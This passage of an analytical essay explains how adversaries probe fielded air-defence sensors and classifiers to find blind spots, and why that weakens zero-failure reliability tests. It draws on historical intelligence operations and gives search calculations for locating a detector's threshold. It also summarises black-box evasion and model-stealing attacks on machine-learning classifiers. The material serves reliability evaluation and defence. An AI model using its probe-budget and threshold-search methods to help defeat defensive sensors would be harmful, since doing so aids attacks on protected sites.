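# How enemies probe fielded weapons and sensors, and what that does to tested reliability

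## What a reliability test promises, and how probing undermines it

In warfare, probing means presenting an enemy's weapon or sensor with an object, a manoeuvre or a signal to see how it reacts. Probing affects how far a reliability figure from peacetime trials can be trusted once the other side has begun to learn from the system's behaviour. Suppose an army buys a system that detects small drones and directs a gun at them. Testers fly 59 drones at it over several weeks in mixed weather, and it catches all 59. After the army fields it, the enemy sends cheap drones without warheads, some at 50 metres and some at 500, some fast and some slow, and records which ones draw fire. After a month, the enemy has found a band of low, slow flight in which the gun has never fired, and it sends its next armed drones through that band. The system would probably still pass its trials, since nobody has broken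 into it or damaged it.

The case is invented, but Ukraine's air defenders describe something close to it. Kulish (2025), in *Russia shifts to massive waves of drone strikes, overwhelming Ukrainian air defense*, reported from Kharkiv that Russian forces use foam or wooden decoys to locate air defence systems and study radar coverage at different altitudes, which helps them model later flight paths. An air defence commander told Kulish that groups of five to ten drones arrive from one sector at different heights, partly to overload the defence and partly to find its positions. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, describes a similar use of the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. The Geran can fly ahead and force radars to emit, which helps planners choose routes. Both sources show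 Russian forces collecting the defence's reactions, which would be the first step in a systematic search, height by height and speed by speed, for what a particular detector fails to recognise. Neither source shows Russian staffs carrying out such a search.

### Classifiers, boundaries and probes

A drone detector of this kind depends on a classifier, software that labels an object based on measurements of it. The measurements may be the strength of its radar echo, its speed, its height and its outline in a camera image, and the labels may be "drone" and "not a drone". In a weapon, the label determines, or helps a crew decide, whether to track the object, raise an alert or fire.

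If a classifier used only speed and height, every possible object could be plotted as a point on a sheet of graph paper. A line called the decision boundary would separate the points that the system reacts to from the points that it ignores or labels differently. A camera image has too many measurements to plot this way, because every pixel is one, but the boundary still exists. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that most predictive models learn only a decision boundary.

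The boundary has to run somewhere, and in practice some drones will fall on the wrong side of it. A designer who wants to catch slower drones must usually accept more alarms over birds, and crews soon stop trusting a detector that wakes them for geese. In the field, moreover, the boundary that matters takes in the guns and the people as well as the software. In May 2025 a spokesperson for Ukraine's Air Force described Russian drones flying above two kilometres, where, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia has changed drone attack tactics against Ukraine to bypass air defense*, they become more visible to radar but stay out of reach of machine guns and mobile fire teams. Those drones crossed no line in the radar's software. They crossed the line between what the defence could shoot at and what part of it could only watch. (The change may have needed no probing at all, since the range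 of a machine gun is hardly a secret.)

Unlike an ordinary attack, a probe succeeds if it gives the enemy information, even if it does no damage. The enemy can learn as much from a drone that the defenders shoot down as from one that they miss, so a defender who counts only kills may record a night of successful probing as a victory. An armed drone sent to do damage also becomes a probe if the enemy records what happens to it. The enemy may record any reaction, meaning anything it can observe the system or its crew doing, such as firing, tracking, changing radar mode or raising an alert.

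### What the enemy can see, and what it wants to learn

Researchers classify attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and works only from its outputs or from a substitute model. Some models return a confidence score along with the label, and an attacker can track how that score changes as the input changes. Under hard-label access, the attacker sees only the final decision. *GuidedRay* (2026), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, describes a strict version in which the attacker receives the top label for each query (one input submitted to the model) and has no access to scores, architecture or training data.

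*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image altered so heavily that the model already gets it wrong. The attack then moves the image back towards the original in small steps, keeping only those after which the model still errs. The final image looks almost like the original but lies just across the decision boundary. The researchers applied the method to two of Clarifai's recognition models, whose inner workings they could not see.

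An enemy watching a gun is in roughly the position of a hard-label attacker, because it sees only whether the drone draws fire. Probing is harder in the field than in the laboratory in some ways, since a gun may stay silent because its crew is reloading, and every probe costs money and may lose a drone. But the enemy can also learn more than a yes or no, for example when a radar changes mode some seconds before the gun fires. *GuidedRay* allows its attacker a fixed maximum number of queries. The wartime equivalent is the probe budget, which is how many probes an enemy can make, and how many it can lose, before it must act on what it has learned.

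The number of probes an enemy needs depends on its aim. An enemy that only wants to locate a threshold already suspects that one quantity matters, such as speed, and looks for the value at which the detector starts to react. A planner can write that value straight into a flight plan.

Another enemy may want just one input that gets through, wherever the boundary runs. The research literature calls this evasion. The enemy doesn't need to understand why the input gets through, as long as it still does the next day. Crude methods can find such an input. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation.

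The most ambitious aim is to copy the whole model. The enemy collects enough pairs of input and reaction to train a surrogate model, or captures a unit and studies it. It can then try thousands of inputs at home without the defender seeing them. NIST reports that researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection system this way, by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real one. An input that fools the copy often fools the original too, though not always. One proposed reason is that models trained for the same task tend to learn decision boundaries that intersect.

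### What the zero-failure test claims

The standards body ASTM (2021) defines reliability as the probability that a product or system will function after a given time or amount of use "under specified conditions". A reliability demonstration test is meant to establish, with a stated degree of confidence, whether equipment is better than a specified level, according to a defence reliability manual from SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society. It does not try to measure the exact probability. *Reliability Test Planning*, DOT&E's guidance for the Pentagon's testers, gives the example of a typical requirement that a fuse in a weapon must ignite with a probability above 90%.

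In the simplest version, the zero-failure test, the testers run n trials and the system passes only if every one succeeds. The number n follows from a short argument. Let R be the required reliability, and imagine a system that only just reaches it. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For any worse system the chance is smaller still. The testers want a run of luck like that to be rare, with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence they wish to state:

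Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(R) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% reliability with 95% confidence, the test needs 59 successes in 59 trials. That number is the ratio of ln(0.05) to ln(0.95), or −2.996/−0.0513 = 58.4, rounded up. As a check, 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, just under 5%, while 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510, just over.

A system whose true reliability is below 95% would pass this test less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good, though readers often take the result that way. DOT&E calls the chance of accepting an inadequate system consumer risk, and the chance of rejecting an adequate one producer risk. The zero-failure test has a high producer risk, since a system with a true reliability of 99% will fail at least once in 59 trials about 45% of the time. Allowing one failure lowers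 this to about 24%, but keeping the same consumer risk then takes 93 trials. Programmes accept the high producer risk because zero-failure tests are faster and cheaper, as *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter in a reliability textbook, points out.

### The assumption that a probing enemy breaks

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. To apply the result to war, the evaluator must also assume that wartime inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs and do not depend on how the system reacted earlier. These assumptions are reasonable for a fuse. Damp, cold and bad powder make fuses fail, and none of them becomes more common because an earlier fuse worked.

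For a detector that an enemy can watch, the assumption needs a closer look. Write s(x) for the chance that the system succeeds against an input x, say a drone of a certain size at a certain height and speed, and p(x) for the share of such inputs in the trials. The tested reliability is then an average over the testers' choices:

tested reliability = Σ p(x) · s(x)

In war the enemy sets the shares. If q(x, t) is the share of input x at time t, the success rate at that point, the campaign reliability, is

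campaign reliability at t = Σ q(x, t) · s(x)

The values of s(x) may be exactly what they were on the test range, with only the shares changed. Shares also change for reasons unrelated to learning, such as the arrival of winter or a new type of drone, and those changes may hurt or help the system. A probing enemy, however, breaks the condition that inputs do not depend on past reactions, and this shifts the distribution in one direction, towards inputs for which s(x) is low.

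Suppose the detector in the opening case misses every drone in the low, slow band and catches all others, and 1% of the flights a test team would plan fall within the band. The detector's true reliability under test conditions is then 99%. The chance that 59 trials include no flight in the band is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%, so the detector is more likely than not to pass with a perfect record. Once the enemy has found the band, the detector catches 50% of drones if the enemy sends half of them through it, and none if the enemy sends them all that way.

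A bigger test would help, but it could still miss a small band. With 299 successes in 299 trials, the testers could state 99% reliability at the same confidence. A test of that size would have a 95% chance of hitting a band that takes up 1% of flights, which helps most if engineers then investigate the failure and fix its cause. But it would have about a three in four chance of missing a band that takes up one flight in a thousand, and an enemy needs only one band. Even when the trials hit a band, it affects the tested reliability only in proportion to how often the testers flew there. More trials of the same kind narrow the confidence interval around the tested reliability, but that reliability is still an average over the testers' flights.

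Existing guidance leaves room for better tests. DOT&E wants mission reliability assessed under realistic combat conditions, and warns testers against pooling data from different test events into a single average. An enemy who learns is arguably one of those conditions, but a fixed list of test flights can't reproduce it, because what the enemy sends next depends on how the system last responded. The test would need an opponent that also learns. How much this learning affects reliability in war is hard to isolate. *Russia’s Massed Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the hit rate of Geran drones at below 10% at one stage and nearly 20% later, and attributes the rise to Russian adaptation. That adaptation included swarming and exhausting interceptors as well as flying through radar gaps, so learning from the defenders' reactions can explain only part of the rise. In March 2025,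 officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, warned that there was no way to assess fielded military AI for its vulnerability to attack. Military Aerospace's *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists evasion and model stealing among the attacks that concerned them.

An evaluator who holds a figure such as "95% with 95% confidence" therefore has more to find out, and the order matters because each answer feeds the next:

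1. What does the system do that the enemy can observe?
2. Given those reactions, how many probes does the enemy need, and can it afford to lose them?
3. How far does reliability fall once the enemy acts on what it has learned, and how quickly?
4. How can a test reveal that fall before the enemy does?
5. What can designers and crews do to slow the learning down?

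## Listing what the enemy can see the system do

An assessment can start by listing everything the system and its crew do that an outsider can detect. Before the gun fires at an arriving drone, a search radar must pick up an echo, software must join successive echoes into a track, and a classifier must label the track. The crew then receives an alert and decides whether to act on it. A commander may have to agree, the drone must come within range, and the gun must have ammunition. An outsider sees few of these steps directly, but many leave a trace, such as a new radar signal, a radio call or people running to the gun.

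If the gun fires at a drone, the enemy can usually conclude that every earlier step allowed it to fire. If the gun doesn't fire, any of those steps may have stopped the process, and the enemy can't tell which. The cause matters because a model's blind spot lasts until somebody corrects it, while a tired crew can be relieved and ammunition can be resupplied. An enemy that mistakes a shortage of shells for a blind spot will plan its raid around a gap that may close overnight. For each reaction, the evaluator therefore needs to know who can observe it, how quickly, how often it would mislead them, and whether it results from the model's decision or from the people and commands behind the model.

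### Gunfire, missiles and lost drones

Gunfire is the easiest reaction to observe. Anyone nearby can hear it, a spotter with a phone can report it in under a minute, and the drone's camera may record the muzzle flash. But gunfire comes late in the chain, so it reflects the combined decisions of the software, the crew and the commander. A missile launch exposes more, because a radar-guided missile and its ground equipment transmit signals during the flight. In the 1960s the United States built drones to draw such missiles and record those signals.

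The missile was the SA-2, the Soviet weapon that had brought down Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane in 1960. American engineers wanted the signals of its proximity fuze, which sets off the warhead near an aircraft, and of the beacon that lets the ground radar's computer follow the missile. *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned*, Soohoo's declassified CIA article about a later version of the SA-2, explains that such signals were hard to pick up from across a border because they were weak and live firings were rare. Soviet crews tested each missile's electronics about once every six months, and the tests leaked thousandths of a watt, perhaps for only a few seconds. Soohoo's solution was an automatic receiver that listened around the clock. If a drone provoked a launch, the missile would emit the signals at full strength and at a known time.

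According to Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, a history that draws on declassified documents, the CIA first wanted such a drone for use over Cuba. It was ready by December 1962, but the Soviets stopped firing SA-2s there just then, and engineers converted the drones for reconnaissance. The idea was revived over North Vietnam under the codename United Effort, but the early flights failed. The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers* recounts that a drone without equipment to strengthen its radar echo drew no missile in 1965, and that a contractor thought it had not looked worth shooting at. In October another drone photographed an approaching missile seconds before the explosion. The programme then had only one drone of the type left, and the programme's manager traced a fault to overheating electronics.

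On 13 February 1966 that last drone flew into North Vietnam with a radar reflector that made it conspicuous, and a missile destroyed it. Before breaking up, the drone relayed the missile's fuze and guidance signals and a measurement of the blast to an EB-66 aircraft at a safe distance. The Americans had varied how conspicuous the drone was and treated the launch as the enemy's reaction. They also learned the characteristics of the missile's signals, which Ehrhard says helped them build jammers. Later that year another drone carried a new Navy defensive pod and drew more than ten missiles before one brought it down. This time the pod was the change being tested, and the number of missiles that missed gave a rough measure of how well it worked.

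The defenders had already fired several missiles at this drone, but someone who knew only that it was still in the air might have concluded that they could not see it. Losses can also mislead. An enemy learns of a loss as soon as the radio link goes dead or the drone fails to return, but drones can crash without being shot down. In early American attempts to catch returning drones by helicopter as they descended under parachutes, 40% of the drones did not survive the recovery, Ehrhard reports. A staff that counted every missing drone as a kill would have credited the defenders with drones that its own helicopter crews had failed to recover safely.

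### Radar signals

Anyone with a suitable receiver in line of sight can record a change in a radar's signal as it happens. Many air defence systems use one radar, or one mode, to search the sky and another to track a chosen object. The switch between them reveals when the system began tracking something. Where software makes that switch without the crew's approval, the enemy can observe the model's decision almost directly, even if the crew then holds its fire.

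The enemy may have to wait for the signal, however. *Quality ELINT* (Nance, 1968) describes a CIA programme that used aircraft to measure radar beams as part of electronic intelligence (ELINT), the interception of radar and similar signals. Radars did not always transmit when or where the aircraft needed them to. Some projects took fewer than six missions, and others took more than 40. One aircraft measured the SA-2's radar from over the Gulf of Tonkin during American air strikes, when the radar crews had good reason to switch it on.

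In 1973, Ehrhard writes, Israeli forces flew target drones that looked like an attacking formation. Egyptian missile radars began to transmit, and missiles that home on radar signals followed close behind the drones. An attacker who does this acts on a reaction within minutes, without first taking a recording home to study.

Radars also switch on for reasons other than detecting something. In *Engineering in the CIA*, Eugene Poteat, a longtime CIA engineer, recalls a huge Soviet radar that the Americans called Hen House. Its exact frequency revealed where it was pointing, so American listeners could work out what it was probably tracking. When controllers in California put a spy satellite launch on hold, the radar switched off, and it came back on the instant the satellite lifted off. An observer with no other information might have concluded that Hen House had an extraordinary range. Poteat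 attributed the timing to Soviet spies tipping off the radar crews.

The enemy's receivers can add errors too. Soohoo reports that noise sometimes passed his automatic receiver's checks, and that an unrelated radar could match the pattern he had set it to detect.

### Radio reports and Project PALLADIUM

A crew's report to its headquarters takes longer than a radar signal, but an enemy who can understand it may learn what the operators think they see, where it is and how high. Encryption hides the words but not the time or length of the transmission. Public air-raid alerts reach anyone with a phone, though they usually draw on many sensors and on an official's judgement about when to send people to shelter.

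In the early 1960s the CIA built a measuring technique on intercepted reports. Poteat (2014) describes it in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, a memoir of his CIA work. The agency was developing OXCART, a spy plane that would fly above 90,000 feet at more than three times the speed of sound, and its designers hoped to make it invisible to radar. President Eisenhower would allow no flights over the Soviet Union unless the CIA could prove that Soviet radars would miss the plane, but the CIA knew very little about those radars. Poteat's team measured the radars' power and coverage from aircraft that flew along the borders and through the air corridors to Berlin. The team still did not know the sensitivity of the receivers or the skill of the operators, because neither gives off a signal that an aircraft can measure.

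The team responded with Project PALLADIUM, which made the radars detect aircraft that did not exist. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. PALLADIUM's equipment received the radar's pulse, held it in a delay line and sent it back. Each extra millionth of a second of delay made the false aircraft appear about 150 metres farther away, and a smoothly changing delay made it appear to fly. Because the team already knew the radar's power and coverage, it could also give the false aircraft any radar cross-section it chose, which is the measure of how large an object appears to a radar.

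The harder problem was to find out which ghosts the Soviet operators had seen. The team considered several possible reactions and found that certain Soviet communications links revealed both detection and tracking. Poteat's earlier article adds that they did so in real time. Every operation therefore needed a CIA team to create the ghost, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, to listen for the response, and a military unit to support them. They worked from ground bases, ships and submarines around the world. They varied the ghost's apparent size, and the reaction they listened for was the operators' report. The smallest ghost reported showed the combined sensitivity of the radar and its crew, so a good radar with an inattentive operator would have looked like a poor radar.

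During the Cuban missile crisis the team wanted the same figure for the SA-2's radar, which crews switched on only when they expected to fire. An American destroyer lay off Cuba, out of sight of the radars near Havana, with only its PALLADIUM antenna above the horizon. The destroyer used the antenna to create a false radar image of a US fighter that seemed about to fly over the island. A submarine that had slipped into Havana Bay was to surface and release balloons carrying metallic spheres of different sizes, which would rise into the false fighter's path.

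The ghost was meant to make the Soviets turn on their SA-2 radars. The team then varied the size of the spheres and listened for the radar operators to report them. The smallest sphere the operators reported would correspond to the smallest aircraft the radar could detect and track.

Cuban fighters took off to intercept the ghost, and the team kept it just ahead of them. NSA's linguists heard a Cuban pilot tell his controllers that he could see the intruder and was about to make a firing pass. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who switched the ghost off. The pilot had reported seeing an aircraft that didn't exist, presumably because his controllers had told him where to look. An analyst who believed his message would have drawn a false conclusion about what a Cuban pilot could see.

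Poteat writes that the operation got its answers, but he doesn't give the size of the smallest sphere, and he was a participant recalling events from half a century earlier. The wider programme concluded that Soviet radars would detect OXCART as soon as it came over the horizon. It also gave designers a radar cross-section target for later stealth aircraft. The US Air Force worried about what the Soviets might learn from American reactions. A CIA history cited by The War Zone blames the Air Force for refusing to share its electronic countermeasures with OXCART, for fear that the flights would give the Soviets too many chances to analyse them.

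Poteat's team used the same kind of intercept to find out whether the Tall King, a powerful new Soviet early-warning radar, could measure an aircraft's height as well as its direction and distance. An RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft over the Sea of Japan suddenly descended 5,000 feet and climbed back, varying only its altitude. A nearby NSA listening post intercepted the Soviets' radio report of the change, so the Americans learned that the Soviet operators knew how high the aircraft was.

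Poteat treats this as an answer about the Tall King itself, but another radar may have supplied the height, since air defences often pair a search radar with a separate height-finder. His memory is the only source for the dive. Nance lists RB-47 flights against the Tall King in the summer of 1963 and describes the kind of towed antenna that Poteat remembers behind the aircraft, but does not mention the dive.

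Counter-drone batteries today may encrypt their reports. Poteat recalls that PALLADIUM's engineers discussed which secondary and seemingly unrelated responses they might watch for when an enemy used encryption or deception. One such response would be a burst of unreadable traffic that always comes ten seconds after a drone crosses a certain line.

### Crews, interceptors and incursions

People and aircraft take minutes to move, and spotters, satellites or a second drone can watch them. Their movements mostly follow from orders, so an enemy learns where interceptors are based, how long they take to arrive and what a commander thinks worth chasing. The enemy may still misjudge what triggered the response. Poteat recalls American submarine captains who correctly concluded that the Chinese were detecting them by radar and sending patrol boats, but thought the radar was detecting their periscopes.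 They asked his team how it could detect something so small. His team replied that it couldn't, and that it was probably picking up a larger mast, which the submarines raised behind the periscope to collect signals. Once the captains lowered those masts, the Chinese stopped detecting the submarines.

With the drones that entered NATO airspace in 2026, outsiders must first work out whether an incursion is a probe at all. NATO (2026) announced that its members had met on 12 August to discuss airspace violations in Poland and Romania. *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that they held Russia fully responsible, but that does not establish why the drones were flown. *From Drones to Limited Incursions* (The Intellectualist, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal* and CBS News, says US officials believe the Kremlin may be increasingly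 open to probing the alliance's defences and President Trump's willingness to react. This is the officials' inference about Russian willingness, reported at third hand, not a stated Russian aim.

Some of the flights have explanations other than probing. The Hague Insider's *NATO intercepts more drones over Europe* (2026) notes that both Ukrainian and Russian drones have entered NATO airspace and forced fighters to respond. Ukraine has little reason to probe the defences of countries that arm it. Nerozzi's *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (2026) recounts that in September Lithuania reported explosives on a Russian drone that NATO jets had shot down. The explosives don't show whether the flight was a probe, since an armed drone can also be used to test defences.

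If Russian staffs are recording these flights, they can learn how fast fighters take off, from which bases, and whether governments let them shoot. Peacetime rules and politics shape all three, so the flights would reveal little about what a classifier recognises. The intent behind such flights may stay unclear for years. When Chinese forces shot down an American drone on 15 November 1964, US officials said the charge of intrusion baffled them. Ehrhard writes that the drone was deliberately sent to exercise Chinese air defences and gather intelligence on how they intercepted aircraft.

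### Why silence is hard to read

Most targets worth attacking have several defences. If a drone passes a gun battery and a missile unit further on destroys it, the enemy can't be sure the gun missed, because the gun crew may have deliberately left the drone to the missile unit. A drone's chances also depend on what else is in the sky. Hush-Kit's *Drone War Vietnam* (2021) reports that the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam between 24 December 1965 and 30 January 1966 but kept sending reconnaissance drones, and lost 16 in 24 missions. The historian Bill Wagner explained that the drones became very vulnerable without the confusion of an accompanying air strike. A flight path that works during a raid may therefore fail for a drone flying alone, even at the same height and speed and in front of the same radar.

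Crews also recognise drones and let them pass. They may be short of ammunition or saving it for a larger target, they may fear hitting houses behind the drone, or their rules of engagement may forbid firing until someone has identified the object by eye. The drone that the battery did not fire at in 1965 may be an example, if the contractor guessed right about how it looked to the battery. Sometimes a decision made far above the crew stops every battery from firing. At the end of 1962, for example, the SA-2 batteries in Cuba would not have fired at an American drone even if their radars had detected it.

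Firing is better evidence than silence, but crews also react to things that are not there. Two American destroyers reported an attack by torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin on a stormy night in August 1964, and Poteat concluded long afterwards that there had been no such attack. Anyone testing the ships' radar that night would have thought the alarm was a response to the test. Crews also improve with practice, so the same input can draw a different reaction a few weeks later. Ehrhard reports that American decoys over North Vietnam worked only until radar operators learned to tell them from the drones they were protecting.

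An enemy can often tell a temporary problem, such as a shell shortage, from a lasting one, such as a blind spot, by repeating a probe on different nights and against different crews. But each repetition uses up one of the limited number of probes the enemy can make.

### An inventory for a notional battery

Suppose a battery guards a power station with a search radar, a tracking radar, one gun and a few interceptor drones. The search radar runs all the time. When the classifier labels an object "drone", the software switches on the tracking radar without human approval. The crew then decides whether to report the object, go to the gun and fire. A sector headquarters decides whether to launch interceptors or alert the public.

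The defender can measure how often each reaction would mislead an observer, because it has a log of the classifier's labels and the enemy doesn't. In an invented trial, testers fly 200 drones, many chosen to be hard to recognise. The classifier labels 160 "drone" and 40 "not drone", and the testers count how often each reaction followed each label. An observer can infer the label from a reaction that nearly always follows "drone" and hardly ever follows "not drone", but learns almost nothing about the label from a reaction that is about equally common after both.

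In this trial of 200 flights, the gun does not fire on 82, but the classifier had recognised the drone on 48 of those. An enemy that assumed the classifier had missed the drone whenever the gun stayed silent would be wrong more often than right. The tracking radar stays off on 42 flights, and the classifier had missed the drone on 38 of those. The crew would probably worry more about the noise of the gun, but an enemy with a radio receiver to detect the radar would learn far more about the classifier than one with a spotter watching the gun.

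| Reaction | Who can observe it | Typical delay | After "drone" (160 flights) | After "not drone" (40 flights) | Whose decision it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking radar switches on | Anyone with a receiver in line of sight | Under 2 seconds | 156 | 2 | The model's, apart from a few times when the crew switches it on by hand |
| Crew runs to the gun | Spotter, second drone overhead | 30 seconds | 144 | 14 | The crew's, prompted by the model or by engine noise |
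| Crew radios headquarters | Listening post; only timing and length if encrypted | 20 seconds | 128 | 10 | The crew's view of the model's label |
| Gun fires | Anyone in earshot, the probe's own camera | 40 seconds | 112 | 6 | The model's and the crew's together, limited by range, orders and ammunition |
| Public alert sounds | Anyone with a phone | 1 to 3 minutes | 96 | 22 | Headquarters', based mostly on other sensors |
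| Interceptor drone takes off | Spotter, the probe's own camera | 1 minute | 40 | 3 | Headquarters', limited by stocks |
| Probe is lost | The enemy's drone operator | At once if the radio link is live | 76 | 6 | Nobody's for certain: hits, neighbouring units, jamming and engine failure look alike |

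## Counting the probes needed to find a threshold

The easiest detector to probe reacts to everything above some value of one physical quantity and ignores everything below it. Suppose a radar-based drone detector reacts this way to a drone's radar cross-section, which determines how large the drone appears to the radar. The enemy can increase the cross-section by fitting reflectors, as the Americans did over North Vietnam. Engineers measure cross-section in decibels (dB), where each 10 dB is a factor of ten. The enemy knows that the detector never reacts at the bottom of a 40 dB range and always reacts at the top, where drones appear 10,000 times larger. It wants to locate the threshold to within 1 dB, or about 26%, so it must find which of 40 one-decibel steps contains the threshold.

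### Halving the range

If every reaction is clear, the quickest search starts in the middle of the range. A reaction to a probe at 20 dB puts the threshold below 20 dB, and silence puts it above, so 20 of the 40 positions remain either way. The second probe leaves 10, and the next four leave 5, at most 3, at most 2, and 1, for a total of six probes. Five probes cannot guarantee the answer, because five yes-or-no results have only 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, fewer than the 40 positions. In general, the number of probes needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of positions, rounded up. For 40 positions, log₂(40) is about 5.3, which rounds up to six.

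The number of probes grows with the logarithm of the range in which the threshold might lie, so a designer gains little by widening that range. Doubling it to 80 dB adds one probe. If a sales brochure gives the threshold to within 5 dB, the enemy needs three probes instead of six.

The count of six applies when each probe gives only a yes or a no. An enemy that can also time the reaction may need fewer probes. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a drone that flies in from 20 km to 2 km strengthens its echo by 40 dB. If detection depends only on the strength of the echo, an enemy that notes where the drone was when the tracking radar came on could in principle locate the threshold in one flight.

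### Misread reactions

Now suppose the enemy misreads one reaction in five, at random and in either direction. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), a paper on ordering items from unreliable comparisons, treats this kind of search as a communication problem. The position of the threshold is a message, each probe carries one yes or no, and noise flips some of the answers. Information theory then limits what a probe can reveal. If e is the error rate, each probe yields at most 1 − H(e) bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question and

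H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At e = 0.2, H(e) is 0.72, so a probe yields at most 0.28 bits. The enemy needs 5.3 bits to single out one position in 40, which takes at least 5.3/0.28, or about 19, probes.

An enemy that must be right nearly every time can't average fewer probes than that, and will probably need more. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote a 1974 result by Burnashev and Zigangirov that gives an average of about 42 probes as enough for 40 positions, one misreading in five and 95% confidence. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved a lower bound of about 25 for the same numbers, though their formula becomes exact only for very large searches.

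| Reactions misread | Most a probe can reveal | Information limit | Enough on average for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 6 probes | 6 probes |
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 bits | 10 | 24 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.28 bits | 19 | 42 |
| 3 in 10 | 0.12 bits | 45 | 92 |
| 2 in 5 | 0.03 bits | 183 | 352 |

If the enemy misreads half of all reactions, no number of probes is enough.

The number of probes also depends on the enemy's method. The obvious method is to repeat each probe and take the majority result, which Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, uses as a benchmark. To be 95% sure of all six steps, an enemy that misreads one reaction in five would have to make each probe 13 times, or 78 probes in all. Gretta and Price describe a method that needs fewer probes and never rules a position out completely, so later results can correct a misreading. At the start, each of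 the 40 positions has a probability of 2.5%. After a reaction at 20 dB, each position below 20 dB rises to 4% and each position above falls to 1%. The enemy then probes where half the probability lies on either side, which is now between 12 and 13 dB instead of at 10 dB.

The same limit applies to reactions that mislead more often in one direction than the other. At the notional battery guarding the power station, the tracking radar came on for 156 of the 160 drones that the classifier recognised and for 2 of the 40 that it missed. If about half the probes fall on each side of the threshold, as in a halving search, an enemy that listens for the radar gets about 0.77 bits per probe and needs at least about 7 probes. The gun fired at 112 of the 160 recognised drones and 6 of the 40 missed ones, so an enemy that watches only the gun gets about 0.24 bits per probe and needs at least about 22.

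### Thresholds that blur

Errors are usually more common near the threshold, where noise and the drone's angle to the radar may determine whether the detector reacts. The same drone can trigger a reaction on one pass and not on the next. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, where the error rate rises sharply near the answer. The searcher has to settle for a value at which the chance of a reaction is close to some target, such as 50%.

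Weapons testers run the same kind of search. STAT COE (2017), a US defence centre for test statistics, describes experiments in which testers fire projectiles at armour and record whether each one penetrates completely. They may want to know V50, the velocity at which a projectile has a 50% chance of complete penetration, or V10, where the chance is 10%. A 2016 tutorial from the defence research institute IDA explains that testers choose the velocity of each shot based on earlier results. Testers of primers and fuzes similarly vary the strength of the blow or electrical pulse meant to set off the device. Armour testers can measure the velocity of a shot and inspect the plate afterwards, while an enemy has to guess how large its drone appeared on radar and why the gun did not fire.

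An attacker needs a point at which most drones get through, rather than the point at which a detector reacts half the time. Confirming such a point can take longer than finding it. The attacker can use the same zero-failure formula that testers use before fielding. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drones of a certain size go undetected, it needs 29 passes in a row without a reaction, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) is 28.4. It may prefer to skip this confirmation and find out from the raid itself.

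### Lost probes

Halving takes no account of losses. If the threshold lies near the bottom of the range, nearly every probe draws a reaction, and the enemy may lose a drone each time. Mathematicians call the problem of searching with few losses the egg-dropping problem. *The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) generalises a version in which someone with two eggs wants to know from which floors of a 36-storey building an egg will survive a fall. An egg that survives is undamaged and can be dropped again.

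Suppose the enemy loses every probe that draws a reaction and recovers all the others. It can make n probes and afford k losses. The results form a string of n outcomes with at most k losses among them. There are C(n, i) strings with exactly i losses, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Each string can point to only one position, so the number of positions that the enemy can tell apart is at most

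C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

Boardman proved that the right search reaches this maximum. (His own formula leaves out the first term, because a building with 39 floors has 40 possible answers, including the one in which the egg survives every fall.)

With one loss allowed, the sum is n + 1, so 40 positions take 39 probes. The enemy has to start at the bottom and go up 1 dB at a time, because its first loss ends the search. With two losses allowed, it needs nine probes, since eight can separate only 37 positions and nine can separate 46. It can send the first at 9 dB and, if it loses that drone, try 1 to 8 dB in order. As long as the drones come back, it sends the next probes at 17, 24, 30, 35 and 39 dB. The steps shrink because each probe leaves one fewer for the 1 dB steps that follow a loss. With three losses allowed, six probes can separate 42 positions. Halving with no limit on losses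 also takes six probes, so allowing a fourth loss would not shorten the longest search.

Shooting down probes therefore slows the search a great deal only when the enemy can spare just one or two drones. It would hardly slow an enemy that sends foam decoys by the dozen. The enemy also doesn't lose a drone every time the battery reacts. The notional battery recognised 160 drones, but only 76 of those failed to return. PALLADIUM lost nothing when a radar detected its false aircraft. By contrast, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) applies the egg-dropping idea to online filters that may suspend an attacker's account after a flagged query.

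Searches that lose fewer drones take more probes, which also gives the enemy more chances to misread a reaction. If it misreads one reaction in twenty, it has a 74% chance of reading six in a row correctly, but only a 14% chance of reading 39 correctly. For example, an engine failure before the search reaches the threshold would look like the loss that marks it.

### Several quantities at once

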